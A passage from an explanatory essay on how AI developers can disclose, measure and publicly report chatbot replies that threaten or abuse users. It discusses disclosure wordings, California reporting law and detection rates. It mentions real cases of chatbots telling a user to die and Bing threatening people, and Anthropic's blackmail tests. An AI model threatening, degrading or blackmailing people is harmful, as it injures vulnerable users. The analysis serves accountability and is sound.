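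| Mechanism | "The program picks likely words based on human writing." | Why it happened | Small effect on creepiness, none detected on agency |
| Capacity | "This chatbot cannot contact anyone or publish your details." | Whether it can act | Von Hagen's comment to TIME |
| Acknowledgement | "This message was abusive, and you should not have received it." | Whether anyone takes it seriously | None from hostile AI messages |

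Only the identity and mechanism approaches have been tested with anything like an unsettling chatbot, and Xu and colleagues gave participants that information before the conversation. In the experiments on intent, the culprits were people. None of these studies shows how any of the wordings would affect someone who had just read "Please die."

For a chatbot without tools, a message to that person could combine several approaches: "The last reply was abusive. A program generated it, and no person wrote it or chose to send it to you. The chatbot cannot contact you outside this window or share your details. If the reply has upset you, you can talk to someone at this number." The first sentence confirms the reader's own judgement, which Google's statement did not do. The third addresses fear of what comes next.

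Every part of the disclosure has to be true. A developer that gave the same text to users of an agent with access to their email would mislead them about the main danger. For such an agent, the developer should first withdraw its permissions, then tell users what the agent could have reached and whether it did anything. The disclosure should also not come from the chatbot that was just abusive, because users have little reason to believe it. Khadpe and colleagues' result for apologies suggests that a named member of staff would be more convincing.

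The standard wording shouldn't tell people how to feel. "There is no need to worry" is a poor message for someone whose heart is racing, and it would be dangerous if the person were suicidal. It also shouldn't say that the user did nothing to cause the reply. As far as anyone knows, that was true of Reddy, but it wasn't true of testers who had spent an hour provoking a chatbot.

Researchers could test these versions by showing volunteers a mild insult, followed by one of the explanations or none, and asking how upset they were then and the next day. The study would need about 1,300 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Xu and colleagues found for creepiness. If the differences were that small, the choice of wording would matter less than whether the person received any real help.

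### What reaches the public

Public reporting is the least developed of the three practices. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to send an annual report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must state how many times the company referred users to a crisis service and describe its procedures for responding to suicidal users and for preventing replies about suicide. The office will publish the data.

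By law, a report may contain only these items, so a company that found a hundred replies urging users to die could not include them. The referral count is no substitute, because it measures how often the company's software recognised distress in a user's messages. It could rise because more users are suicidal, because the software has improved or because more people are using the product.

A California law from September 2026 creates another possible route. It requires developers to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An auditor could reasonably ask how often a chatbot attacks children without provocation, but people outside the company might not learn the answer.

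Developers describe their tests of a new model in documents called system cards, and sometimes in separate studies. These can contain precise rates, but the rates may come from scenarios built to provoke bad behaviour rather than from ordinary use, as in Anthropic's blackmail tests. Incident databases contain real events, such as Seth Lazar's exchange with Bing, but they include only events that somebody noticed and made public, so they can't show how common such events are.

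Company incident reports are a newer source. In a 2026 investigation described by The Next Web, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to examine what models had done to other people's computer systems. None of those actions required a hostile message to a user. A developer that can search on that scale could presumably also look for replies that threaten or degrade users, although searching customers' private conversations raises privacy problems that searching its own tests does not.

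Sometimes a company tells the public nothing beyond a remark to a reporter. Nobody could work out how often Bing had threatened someone from Microsoft's comment about a handful of examples among a million testers, because the handful consisted of cases people had publicised and each tester could have had many conversations.

### The case for publishing rates and effects

A published rate would let outsiders check claims like Google's that it had acted to prevent similar replies. At the earlier made-up rate of one such message in every 50 million conversations, a developer would expect two cases in 100 million. If it changed something and found no cases in the next 100 million, that would be only weak evidence of success, because there would be about a 14% chance of finding none even if the change had done nothing. In a billion conversations, it would expect twenty cases, so finding none would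 be very strong evidence that the rate had fallen.

This assumes that the software catches every case. If it catches half, the developer would expect to find only one case in 100 million conversations, and the chance of finding none rises to about 37%. A published count should therefore include an estimate of how many messages the search misses. Otherwise, the companies that search hardest will appear to have the worst chatbots, and stopping the search will be the easiest way to improve the figures.

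Besides counting hostile messages, a developer could report how many recipients it contacted, how many answered its questions, and how distressed they were on the day and a week later. Public concern might reasonably fall if most had forgotten the message by the next morning, but a very low rate of hostile messages would be a weak defence if one in ten recipients still slept badly after a week. The share who answered is important because those who didn't may be the least upset or the most.

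Publication could cause needless alarm. For a hypothetical chatbot, a rate of one hostile message in 50 million conversations could also be reported as about 1,040 messages a year, which would make a much more frightening headline. But a developer that published only the rate could be accused of hiding that about a thousand people were affected. It should publish both figures, along with the severity of the messages.

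Some alarm would be justified, and withholding information has drawbacks too. Sumedha Reddy told CBS News that people with a thorough understanding of AI said such things happened "all the time", which did not match her own experience. Without figures, neither she nor they could show how unusual the message was. A recipient who learns that the same chatbot has sent similar text to strangers may find it easier to believe that the message wasn't about them.

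Imitation is a more serious objection to publishing the messages themselves. Users might copy the prompts to see whether they still work, much as Replika users once challenged each other to hand the chatbot imaginary weapons. A suicidal reader could come across the text without warning. The messages may also end up in later models' training data. A large public collection of real chatbot threats would probably add only slightly to the internet text about evil AI that Anthropic blames for its models' blackmail.

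These risks come mainly from the wording and the prompts, not from the numbers. A developer could publish counts, severity and recipients' reactions, and give full transcripts, with names and personal details removed, only to researchers and regulators who agree to protect them. When a recipient has already made a message public, as Reddy did, withholding it would achieve little. In other cases, the developer should ask the recipient first, because with only twenty messages a week, even a short description of the conversation could let a friend or employer recognise the recipient.
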